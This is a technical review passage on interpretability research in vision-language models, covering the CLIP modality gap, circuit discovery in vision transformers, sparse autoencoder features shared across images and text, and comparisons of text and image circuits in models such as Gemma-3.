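Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave the first account. An untrained network sends all its inputs into a narrow cone, two encoders with different random weights have different cones, and contrastive training then keeps the cones apart at a distance that depends on the temperature. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in an idealized simulation that excluded the suspected causes, which suggests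 that the contrastive loss itself is responsible. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) attributes the gap to local minima, where matching pairs are correctly ranked but still far apart and training does little to move them. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training, and an imbalance in how much information pictures and captions contain. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) weakens the older idea that the gap arises because the encoders' initial vectors collapse into a few dimensions. It shows that a gap can form without such a collapse, and that a collapse need not produce a gap.

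The effect on labels is easier to work out. In the simple model of *Hide and Seek* (2026), each vector is its modality's mean plus an offset for the concept. For a picture with offset v and a candidate label with offset w, the inner product is

(μ_img + v)·(μ_txt + w) = μ_img·μ_txt + v·μ_txt + μ_img·w + v·w

Only v·w measures whether the label fits the picture. The first two terms are the same for every label. The third differs between labels but doesn't depend on what is in the picture, so it raises the scores of words that go with pictures in general. In an invented example, "dog" scores 0.20 on v·w and 0.02 on the third term, while "pics" scores 0.05 and 0.20, so "pics" has the higher total, 0.25 to 0.22. SpLiCE decomposed CLIP's actual average image vector into words and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post".

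Subtracting each modality's mean (centring) removes the unwanted terms, and with them one known bias in the labels. Both SpLiCE and *From Weights to Concepts* do this. TextSpan avoids part of the problem without centring, because an offset common to all images doesn't vary between them. However, in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), aligning the means left the image and text distributions clearly different. A method based on features common to both modalities matched the distributions better but did worse at retrieval. Centring also doesn't reliably improve CLIP's classification accuracy. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), with captions suited to each dataset, it changed accuracy by between −4.2 and +4.1 points, depending on the dataset.

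### Circuits in vision transformers

A label describes what a head adds to the image vector, but not how earlier layers produced that contribution, which circuit analysis tries to trace. Circuit work on images had mostly dealt with neurons and channels, while the automated methods for finding connections came from research on language models. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether those methods work on vision transformers, where no single token holds the object.

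The Vi-CD method treats attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. An edge is the contribution that one node makes to another's input through the residual stream. For a class such as "zebra", the method uses 128 photographs that the model classified correctly, and a copy of each with the zebra cut out and the hole filled with plausible background. For each edge in turn, Vi-CD swaps in the activation from the zebra-free copy. If the score for "zebra" barely changes, it permanently deletes the edge. To keep the search manageable, all the heads in a layer share a single input node.

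A circuit counts as faithful if

accuracy(full model) − accuracy(circuit) ≤ ε

for some small ε. In ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class. The strongest rival was EAP-IG, a faster gradient-based method from language-model research, which needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. A simpler gradient method was hardly better than deleting edges at random. Results on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, followed the same pattern.

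Circuit methods from language models can work on vision encoders, at least for recognising one class of object in a medium-sized model. The slow version transferred much better than the approximations that make circuit analysis computationally practical, and Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once.

The test also uses only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that labeled almost every image "zebra" would pass. There is some evidence that the circuits are more selective than this. Combining the circuits for two classes gave a network that could distinguish the two classes, and the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more edges with each other than with the circuit for "revolver".

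Steering provides causal evidence. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for typographic attacks and suppressed the direction associated with the added text along the circuits' edges. The success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. They had chosen the steering strength to reduce attack success by about 90%, so the loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative. That accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, but the defence against text around the picture's border lowered it from 57.1% to 49.9%. Steering the same number of random edges suppressed the attacks much less.

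Different photographs of the same class give somewhat different circuits. Their overlap (the edges in both circuits divided by the edges in either) was 0.6–0.8. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the model. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) see such instability as overfitting to the examples, and note that language-model circuits have the same problem. They rerun the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components it selects consistently. This guarantees that adding, removing or replacing up to r examples won't change the circuit, though r was just 1 in their default setting for images.

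Their results also show how odd the accuracy measure can be. In ResNet-101, the stable circuits scored 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On a set of unusually hard photographs, the stable circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. Anani and colleagues attribute this to removing misleading features. That may be part of the reason, but each circuit was again tested only on its own class. A circuit that scores so much higher than the model is also not reproducing the model's behaviour.

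### What the labels miss

CLIP has trouble telling "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the problem in the comparison between image and text, since each encoder's own vectors record which colour belongs to which object. A head could therefore carry relational information that no comparison with sentences would reveal. CLIP also handles negation poorly. The SpLiCE team found that a word and the same word with "not" in front had very similar vectors, more similar on average than those of a photograph and its caption.

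CLIP may have no single part that can be labelled with an abstract concept. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained transcoders on CLIP's MLP blocks and traced how it recognised icons for abstract words. For "angry", the route ran through features for concrete things such as fire and a face. Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution made the right word about seven times less likely, while noise in random features had a far smaller effect. The icons follow familiar conventions, so CLIP may process photographs differently. The labelling also discards any word for something that isn't in the picture, which makes the routes look more sensible. For example, a feature that responds to both red things and circles gets the label "red" whenever the icon has no circle.

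A head can also have more than one function. TextSpan describes only what a head adds directly to the image vector, and the same head may pass something quite different to later layers. The labels are hard to extend to earlier layers because, in a 12-layer encoder, the internal directions seem to align with the output space only from about layer 9. A head can also have a clear label without being useful. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing just one of 144 heads could raise CLIP's retrieval score by up to 1.2%. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some of the heads TextSpan could not label clearly may have no coherent role, that the sentence pool may lack the right description, or that several heads may make sense only together.

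## Do sparse autoencoders find the same concepts in images and text?

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on photographs and captions has a feature that is active on both pictures of cats and the word "cat". The claim that the model has a single concept of a cat could then mean three different things.

A shared label is the easiest match to establish. It means that "cat" describes both the pictures and the sentences that activate the feature most. A shared direction is a stronger claim, because it requires cat photographs and the word "cat" to move the activations along the same vector. A shared effect is causal, so strengthening the feature must change the output in the same way whether researchers edit the image tokens or the word tokens. Two different vectors can both fit the label "cat", and a vector that is active on both kinds of input may affect the output through only one of them.

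In contrastive models, autoencoders mostly find separate image and text features for the same concept, with related but clearly different directions. In vision-language models, many features are active on both images and text, but most of them seem to mean something different in each. Very few experiments have tested whether a feature has the same effect in both.

### One modality or both?

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on three contrastive models (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2) and on AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece. They used 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs with labelled objects, and gave each feature a modality score:

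mean strength on images / (mean strength on images + mean strength on captions)

A cat feature with average strengths of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions would score 0.9. In all four models, almost every feature was active nearly exclusively on either images or captions.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about CLIP and classed most of their features as cross-modal. They used a similar ratio, averaged over matching pairs of images and captions, but a very different cut-off. They counted a feature as cross-modal if its ratio was within one standard deviation of the average for all features. If the ratios have a bell-shaped distribution, this rule classes about two-thirds of the features as cross-modal, whatever the average is. For example, if the average were 0.30 and the standard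 deviation 0.15, a cat feature four times as strong on captions as on images (a ratio of 0.20) would count as cross-modal. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how the papers define "cross-modal".

An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one. For a photograph of a tabby, a "tabby" feature might carry the information that the animal is a cat while the "cat" feature stays inactive.

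CLIP can match a cat photograph to its caption without any shared feature. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ its strength, then, leaving out bias terms and reconstruction error,

image · caption = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(image) zⱼ(caption) (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Papadimitriou and colleagues compare image and text features with a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly two features are active together on matching images and text by the cosine similarity of their directions. An image feature for cats and a text feature for cats will raise this score as long as their directions overlap. The researchers also found that many single-modality features were almost orthogonal to the directions that separate images from text, so these features do more than record whether the input was an image or text.

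The most used features are fairly reproducible across training runs. In five runs on SigLIP2, the average similarity between matched features was 0.92 for the 512 most used, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation, but only 0.16 for the full dictionaries of 4,096. An autoencoder would probably find a common concept such as "cat" in every run, but a rare breed only in some.

### Two directions for one cat

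Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested the geometric claim by training separate autoencoders on the image vectors and text vectors of four contrastive models. For each of 65 COCO categories, such as cats, they found the image feature that best picked out photographs of the category and the text feature that best picked out captions about it. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, where 0 would mean identical directions and 90 perpendicular ones.

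Random variation between training runs does not explain the difference, because pairs of image features and pairs of text features from independently trained autoencoders were closer together than image-text pairs. Lee and colleagues also show that some difference is to be expected in any model with a modality gap.

The angle explains why autoencoders tend to learn two cat features. Suppose the image direction and the text direction both have length 1 and their inner product is ρ. A single shared feature does best if it points halfway between them, and its average squared error is then

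(1 − ρ)/2 × mean(z²)

With ρ = 0.489, the shared feature misses about 26% of the squared signal. Two separate features miss none, so an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary will learn the separate features. Some methods add a penalty that pushes matching images and captions to activate the same feature, but Lee and colleagues show that a strong enough penalty makes the autoencoder learn the halfway direction, with its error.

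They recommend training the autoencoders separately, then pairing their features by how often they are active on matching images and captions. They tested this on CLIP with image-caption pairs from the web, keeping the total number of parameters equal. When captions were ranked using only feature strengths, a correct caption came first for 6.1% of COCO images with a shared autoencoder, 7.1% with the better of two penalty methods, and 16.0% with the paired autoencoders. On ImageNet classification, the same penalty method scored slightly higher than the paired autoencoders, at 26.6% against 25.1%. *SAVERA* (2026) uses one shared encoder but separate decoders for the image encoder, the connecting network and the text, so one feature can have several directions.

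### When a shared feature has two meanings

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) trained autoencoders on image and text tokens at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. With the ordinary method, 66–77% of the features that could be described had both an image description and a text description. Among the features with both, the two descriptions agreed for only 29–33%, even though image and text tokens pass through the same layers of the model.

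A vision-language model first described the active image patches in words. One language model then wrote both descriptions and judged whether they agreed. Some of the mismatches may be labelling errors, but others look real, such as a feature from the team's improved autoencoder that was active on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Activity in both modalities is therefore weak evidence even for a shared label.

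The improved autoencoder, S²AE, makes use of the fact that neighbouring patches often show the same object. It divides each picture into 20 regions, based on how much the patches attend to one another and how close together they are. Let s(j, g) be the square root of the number of patches in region g on which feature j is active. Training adds two penalties:

exclusive penalty = average over features of (Σ_g s(j, g))²

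group penalty = average over regions of Σ_j s(j, g)

A cat feature that is active on four patches adds 2² = 4 to the exclusive penalty's average if the patches are all in one region, but 4² = 16 if they are in four different regions. The group penalty encourages patches within a region to share features. Four patches in a region add 2 if they have the same active feature, but 4 if each activates a different one.

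At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The autoencoder still explained over 99% of the variance, with 180–215 active features per token instead of 256. But the overlap score is partly circular, because it uses the same kind of regions that the penalties reward.

The share of two-modality features with matching descriptions also rose at every layer, by up to 4.3 percentage points. But fewer of S²AE's describable features were active on both modalities. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all describable features that were active on both and had matching descriptions. That share rose from 22.7% to 24.3% at layer 5 but fell at the other three layers, for example from 21.9% to 14.1% at layer 15. S²AE seems to produce tidier image features more than it produces shared concepts. Liao and colleagues did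 not test the effect of changing a feature.

### Concepts at several levels

Whether "cat" is one feature also depends on how finely the dictionary divides things up. A large dictionary may have features for tabbies, kittens and sleeping cats but none for cats in general. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, address this by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The two train together on

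loss(activations) + α × loss(first-level directions)

where α sets the weight of the second level. In one of their examples, the first-level features "truck" and "jeep" belong to the second-level feature "vehicle".

Zhao and colleagues tested SAE++ against eight other kinds of autoencoder on Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, using four image datasets. Their coherence score is the average similarity between the images that activate different features in the same group. SAE++ scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, between 0.74 and 0.99. The next-best autoencoder overall, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, scored between 0.46 and 0.99. A much simpler method, clustering the first-level directions after training, scored 0.70 on ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, reasonably close to SAE++'s 0.78. The researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't penalise duplicates,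 so a group of near-identical cat features would score very highly.

SAE++ covers only visual concepts. It may show how a model groups pictures of cats, but it doesn't show whether the model puts the word "cat" in the same group.

### Making image tokens fit text features

Labelling image features is difficult, while researchers have already labelled many features of text-only language models. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse those labels. Their method, VISTA, starts with a frozen image encoder, a frozen language model and the published text autoencoders for that language model. It trains only the connecting network, a single matrix, to minimise

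text-prediction loss + average over layers of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is an image token at one layer of the language model and ĥ is its reconstruction by that layer's text autoencoder. The second term is large when text features cannot express the token, so training pushes the connecting network to produce tokens that text features can express. Kravets and colleagues applied this term to the first five layers. They trained on about 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions. Their language models were Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) and Llama-3.1-8B.

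To measure VISTA's effect, they took the three strongest text features for each image at each layer and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite whether at least one label fitted something in the picture. With Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, VISTA roughly tripled the rate of matches, to 63%. The rate was still 58% on sketches, clip art and other images unlike the training photographs. With VISTA, accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about images, fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for Gemma-2-2B but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama.

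Shared labels could still be a by-product of the measurement, so the team also tested whether the features affect the model's output. In 100 COCO photographs, they subtracted a text feature's direction from the image tokens covering an object, or added the direction for something else. An edit scored 0 if it failed, 1 if it worked but the model invented other details, and 2 if it worked cleanly. The table gives the average scores for Gemma-2-2B.

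| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary training | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary training | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, adding "dog" to the patches showing a cat on a couch made the model describe a dog on the couch. Removing "cat" made it describe a person sitting there, perhaps because the language model fills the gap with something plausible.

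The results with CLIP were poor, apparently because information about each part of an image doesn't stay in the tokens for that part. The token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within that object's bounding box only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. This also complicates the comparison with earlier autoencoders trained on images. VISTA's scores with DINOv2 were 35% and 47% higher than the best of theirs, but they used CLIP. VISTA scored lower than they did when it used CLIP as its encoder and Gemma-2-2B as its language model.

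VISTA is good evidence that a frozen language model can work with image tokens built from its text features. It is weaker evidence about models trained in the ordinary way, because its extra loss term created the fit that the tests then measured. The models trained without that term in the same experiments are better evidence, and the text directions had little effect in them. Gemma's image tokens fit the text features only in the last layers, and Llama's never did.

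Even this doesn't show that ordinary models lack shared directions. Kravets and colleagues compared each layer's image tokens with text features from the same layer and made their edits in the first two or three layers. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering a language model most resemble text from its middle layers, so a text autoencoder from layer 8 or 16 might have fitted those image tokens better. Image tokens are also often much larger in magnitude than word vectors, so an edit strong enough for VISTA's tokens may have been too weak for ordinary ones. Feucht and colleagues' tractor-to-revolver edit did work in an ordinary Qwen3-VL.

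In one small test in the VISTA experiments, Kravets and colleagues came close to checking for a shared effect. They applied the same change, less "cat" and more "dog", to word tokens without a picture, and the model wrote about a dog running in a park. When they applied it to the image tokens, the model described the dog on the couch. But when they edited the word tokens with the picture present, the model described a dog with a cat beside it. The change therefore brought up dogs in both modalities but removed the cat only when applied to the image tokens. The test used a single picture and a model trained to fit text features.

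### Steering compared with simpler methods

Steering with autoencoder features can change what ordinary vision-language models say about a picture. Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL-4B with ten of their second-level concepts, testing each one on 100 COCO images, and had four language models judge the answers.

| Features edited | Concept successfully added | Concept successfully suppressed |
|---|---|---|
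| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random features | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Group from nested dictionaries | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single SAE++ feature | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Adding a concept was much easier than suppressing one, which even the best method failed to do in most cases. The 12.4% for random features suggests that some of the apparent suppression comes from disturbing the model. In these tests, the team fed reconstructed activations back into the model, which can itself cause damage.

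Steering can also help label features. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image, strengthen one feature in its image encoder, and ask what it sees. The answer, such as "a cat", becomes a label that describes how the feature affects the output and not only which images activate it. Larger language models gave better explanations, and combining this method with the usual one based on top-activating images worked best. *Dr. No* (2026) steers features to make a vision-language model decline questions it cannot answer from the image.

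There is little evidence on whether any of this requires an autoencoder. According to Kravets and colleagues, an earlier study by Pach and colleagues found that autoencoder directions were better than ordinary steering vectors at both adding and removing visual concepts. On the text benchmark for controlling a model's language, ordinary vectors did much better than autoencoder directions. The VISTA and SAE++ steering tests compared autoencoders mainly with other autoencoders and left out ordinary steering vectors. These vectors are an obvious baseline for future tests because making one for "cat" requires only some photographs with cats and some without.

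## Do vision-language models handle pictures and text with the same circuits?

A vision-language model can count the trees in a picture and count how often the word "tree" occurs in a list. If it used one circuit for both, much of what researchers know about how it handles text could also apply to pictures. The evidence so far suggests that the model takes in the picture and the list with different components but works out the answer in much the same way.

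### Changing one fact in a picture

To find a circuit, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ in a single fact, which are hard to make for pictures.

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), an early study, instead traced BLIP by adding random noise to its image vectors. BLIP is a vision-language model in which words take up image information through cross-attention. Restoring clean activations helped only in the last few layers, which suggested that BLIP might process images and words independently until then.

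That result now looks like an effect of the noise. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) used semantic image pairs, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In BLIP, these pairs showed that MLP blocks in the middle layers mattered, while noise picked out only the last layer. The team justifies the pairs partly by pointing out that this pattern resembles earlier findings from text, which is a questionable standard if the aim is to learn whether models process images the way they process text.

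The puppy and the goat are also in two different photographs, so more than the animal changes. When Golovanevsky and colleagues had an image generator edit a single photograph instead, the results were similar, but the generator sometimes added extra fingers to a hand. Recolouring avoids this problem. Rudman's talk abstract, *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a dataset in which a yellow banana is recoloured purple. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 672 examples from this dataset, with altered colours or sizes, to compare a model's circuits before and after compression.

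Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest pairs, in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They edited one region of a picture, for instance turning a traffic light red, and pasted that region into the original so that every other pixel stayed the same. The region typically covered less than 3% of the picture. Three models then judged whether each picture was safe in combination with a request such as "Can I cross now?" The models judged both pictures correctly in 66 cases. Adding noise to the image tokens of the unsafe picture changed the verdict in only 28 of these, even with three attempts each. In those 28, tracing with noise pointed to nearly the same layers as tracing with the edited pairs, so noise did not give misleading results here.

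Even an edit this local affects image tokens outside the edited region, because the image encoder spreads the information. Before the verdict reached the end of the prompt, copying the edited region's tokens from the safe picture recovered 34–57% of the difference in the verdict, depending on the model. Copying all the other image tokens recovered 30–42%.

The choice of corruption matters more for some questions than for others. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced pictures with noise, plain black or plain white in Qwen3-VL-4B, then restored the activations at the text positions in every layer. The model gave the right answer about 95% of the time on relations and locations under all three corruptions, but recognition varied from 82% with noise to 92% with black or white. The choice matters more for the finer question of how a patch's causal importance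 relates to its location. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced image encoders and found little relation under either diffusion noise or blur, but in LLaVA-NeXT the small correlation changed sign between the two.

In a third approach, researchers give the model the same task in text and in pictures, find a circuit for each version separately, and then compare the circuits. This avoids having to compare one edited word with one edited image patch.

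### Measuring faithfulness

Before comparing two circuits, researchers have to know that each one accounts for the model's behaviour. The usual measure is faithfulness. Suppose the correct answer for a picture is "two", and another picture from the same task has the answer "four". Let LD be the logit of "two" minus the logit of "four". The researcher runs the first picture but replaces every component outside the circuit with its activation from the second picture. Then

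faithfulness = [LD(circuit) − LD(nothing kept)] / [LD(full model) − LD(nothing kept)]

where "nothing kept" means that every component takes its activation from the second picture. With invented numbers, the full model might have an LD of 6.0, the circuit 4.2, and the model with nothing kept −4.0, since it now favours "four". The circuit's faithfulness is

(4.2 + 4.0) / (6.0 + 4.0) = 0.82

The measure is based on how strongly the model prefers an answer, so a circuit can score 80% and still choose the wrong answer if the full model only slightly preferred the right one.

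### Five tasks in two formats

The main comparison is by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They wrote five tasks in both formats:

- counting objects in a picture, or words in a list
- solving a sum such as "56 + 14", typed or shown as an image
- naming the colour of an object by its position in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, given the name or a photograph
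- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

The three models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, did better on the text version in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, Pixtral answered 83.4% of the factual questions when given the name and 45.0% when given the photograph.

The researchers divided each prompt into the data (the picture, or the text that replaced it), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. A circuit consisted of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at particular positions. There were too many of these components to patch one at a time, so they estimated each one's effect from gradients and kept the smallest set of top-scoring components with a faithfulness above 80% on separate test prompts. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for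 pictures.

Nikankin and colleagues attribute the larger circuits for pictures to the larger number of tokens. The choice of counterfactuals may also have contributed. Each picture was paired with a random picture that had a different answer, so the circuits may include components that respond to irrelevant differences between the two. The sums had the smallest picture circuits in all three models, which fits this explanation because they were shown as black text on a white background, with little else to differ. But sums also had small text circuits in two of the models.

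Overlap was the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so the team corrected for this:

corrected overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

On average, the text and picture circuits had only about 18% of their components in common.

| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Result of swapping the text and picture components |
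|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0% | No better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Nearly as faithful as the original |
| Answer position | 38% | Nearly as faithful as the original |

The low overlap at the question is surprising because the question's wording is almost the same in both versions. Gemma-3 also had separate circuits, even though its developers trained its language model on pictures from the beginning.

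These percentages depend on the method. In the vision transformers that Żukowska and colleagues studied, gradient-based estimates worked poorly, and even circuits for the same class overlapped only partly, so the realistic maximum overlap is probably below 100%. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap in language models even when the tasks are unrelated, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task. Nikankin and colleagues averaged head overlap with neuron overlap, so part of the 38% could come from heads that the model needs for any short answer.

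The search also returns one circuit per task by design. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this would hide any differences in how a model handles different examples. For instance, a model might recognise two bananas at a glance but count seven another way, and the search would merge the two mechanisms.

### Swapping parts of the circuits

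Circuits with different components can still do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues took the picture circuit for a task, replaced its question components with those from the text circuit, and measured the mixed circuit's faithfulness on pictures. They also did the reverse swap, measuring faithfulness on text, and repeated the procedure for the data and answer components. A score of 0 meant the swapped-in components did no better than the same number of random ones, and 1 meant they did as well as the originals.

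Swapping the components at the question or answer position made little difference, but swapping the data components lowered faithfulness to the random level. The researchers ignored exact positions when swapping the data components because no image patch corresponds to a particular word in the list.

The swap changes which components keep their normal activations but does not move any activations between prompts. It therefore shows that the components found with text are also sufficient for pictures at those two stages, which suggests that the model has spare components for the same work. It does not establish that the two sets follow the same steps. Sufficiency may be enough for reusing a circuit diagram from text, but disabling a behaviour is harder because switching off the text components could leave the picture components working.

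### Moving late image tokens to earlier layers

The circuits differed mainly at the data stage, so Nikankin and colleagues examined the image tokens. At each layer, they compared every image token with the tokens of the matching text and recorded the highest cosine similarity. The average of these values rose through the network, but it became high only after the question tokens had already taken up much of the relevant information from the picture.

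That suggested a way to improve the answers, called back-patching. The model processes the picture once, and the researcher saves the image tokens from a later layer. The model then runs again, and the researcher replaces its image tokens at an earlier layer with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual, with no retraining. For Gemma-3's sums, moving image tokens from layer 32 to layer 5 worked best.

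Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment. Without that one large gain, the average would be roughly 3.7. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test about photographs, the three models gained 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 points. These results come from the best of many combinations of layers, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

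Back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, and the extra computation alone might help. As a control, the team back-patched the text versions, whose tokens already had the format of text. The gains were smaller than those for pictures in roughly 79% of cases. This supports the alignment explanation, but Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3 already solved about 99% of the typed sums, so there was almost no room for improvement. On facts, where there was more room, the control usually helped these two models more than back-patching the pictures did.

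Repeating the procedure lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. The team attributes this to the activations becoming less and less like those that occurred in training. About two-thirds of the gap remains unexplained. For factual questions, part of the difficulty may be recognising the person or landmark, which has to happen before the activations contain anything useful to move.

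### Tracing circuits in Gemma-3-4B

Attention heads and neurons show where the circuits differ but reveal little about what they compute. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to examine the circuits in more detail. They trained one transcoder for each of the 34 MLP blocks in Gemma-3-4B's language model, using text, captioned photographs and questions about images. For a given picture and prompt, they computed an attribution graph, labelled its features, and grouped those with similar roles by hand.

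The researchers labeled each feature that responded to image tokens by looking at the pictures that activated it most and at maps of the image encoder's attention. In the lower layers, most features responded either to visual patterns or to text. Features that combined a thing's appearance with its name generally appeared only from about layer 20. There were exceptions, such as a feature for numerals between 0 and 5 that a picture of a sum activated in a much earlier layer.

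Some associations seemed to be purely visual. A photograph of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions even before the word "sea" appeared in the prompt. A picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it showed neither.

The clearest intervention also used Mars. The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". In the middle layers, they switched off the features for Mars's appearance and switched on those they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the visual features can control the answer, at least in this example.

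In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained their own transcoders on the same model. In their examples, removing the ten image patches that transcoders ranked highest for a word lowered that word's probability more than removing those chosen by sparse autoencoders. When they paired pictures with questions the model can answer without the picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?", removing the highest-ranked patches had almost no effect, so the method does not attribute every answer to the picture.

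### The six-finger case

When Yang and colleagues showed Gemma-3-4B a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5. The logit for 6 was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. The attribution graph showed a direct route from the image tokens, through a visual feature for both a hand and the number five, to the answer "5". The model seemed to recognise a hand and supply the usual number without counting.

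The graph does not show where the error began. In their main account, the researchers describe visual features for "6" that stronger hand features suppress, and they attribute the error to both the image encoder and the language model. In a more detailed appendix, however, they report finding no feature for six. They suggest there that the encoder may not have represented the extra finger strongly enough, or that the language model may have ignored it. The model has features for groups of three objects, so it can represent some counts.

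These explanations require different repairs. If information about the sixth finger never reaches the image tokens, no change to the language model can recover it from them. To help locate the error, researchers could train a linear probe to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands, first on the encoder's output and then on the image tokens. If the probe worked in both places, the language model would be the more likely source of the error. A feature's absence from the graph is weaker evidence, because the transcoder may have split the concept among several features or missed it.

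### Costs and limits of the tracing

Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips. Computing one attribution graph took 20 minutes, but collecting examples to label its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours on one chip. Pictures make labelling slow because the 256 image tokens of a simple picture may be no more informative about a feature than a single word, while a paragraph of a few hundred words can provide hundreds of useful examples.

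Labelling by hand also relies heavily on judgement. Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate visual features active at once, and someone had to decide which to group together. Another person might group them differently and get a different circuit. The attention maps were often hard to read or missed the relevant region. Transcoders that span several layers might merge some of the duplicates, but the team used a separate one for each layer.

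Another limitation is that the researchers intervened on a replacement model, with transcoders in place of the MLP blocks. Such a model can differ a good deal from the original, as in the earlier 18-layer example. The researchers also judged the changes by looking at the outputs, and did not report how often a patch like the one from Mars to Earth succeeds. Repeating the Mars patch in the unmodified Gemma-3, on a few hundred pairs of pictures, would be a much stronger test.

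In a follow-up, Damianos and colleagues used five properties of the graphs, such as the distance between connected tokens, to predict which of 150 answers contained invented details. Given one such answer and one correct answer, the prediction ranked them in the right order 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also found that only 4 of 40,960 features were active on a single word, while about half were active on 21 to 100 different words. Counting words is a harsh test, since a good feature for animals should respond to many words, but the result does suggest caution about giving each feature a one-word label. Both projects studied the same 4-billion-parameter model, in which image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so their results may not hold for LLaVA or Qwen.

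### Does alignment come early or late?

Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens become similar to text only in later layers. LatentLens found readable image tokens from the very first layer. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. For an image token at layer l, the scores are

same-layer score = highest cos(image token at l, text token at l)

LatentLens score = highest cos(image token at l, text token at any saved layer)

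An example with invented similarities shows how both can be right.

| | Text at layer 2 | Text at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Image token at layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Image token at layer 12 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

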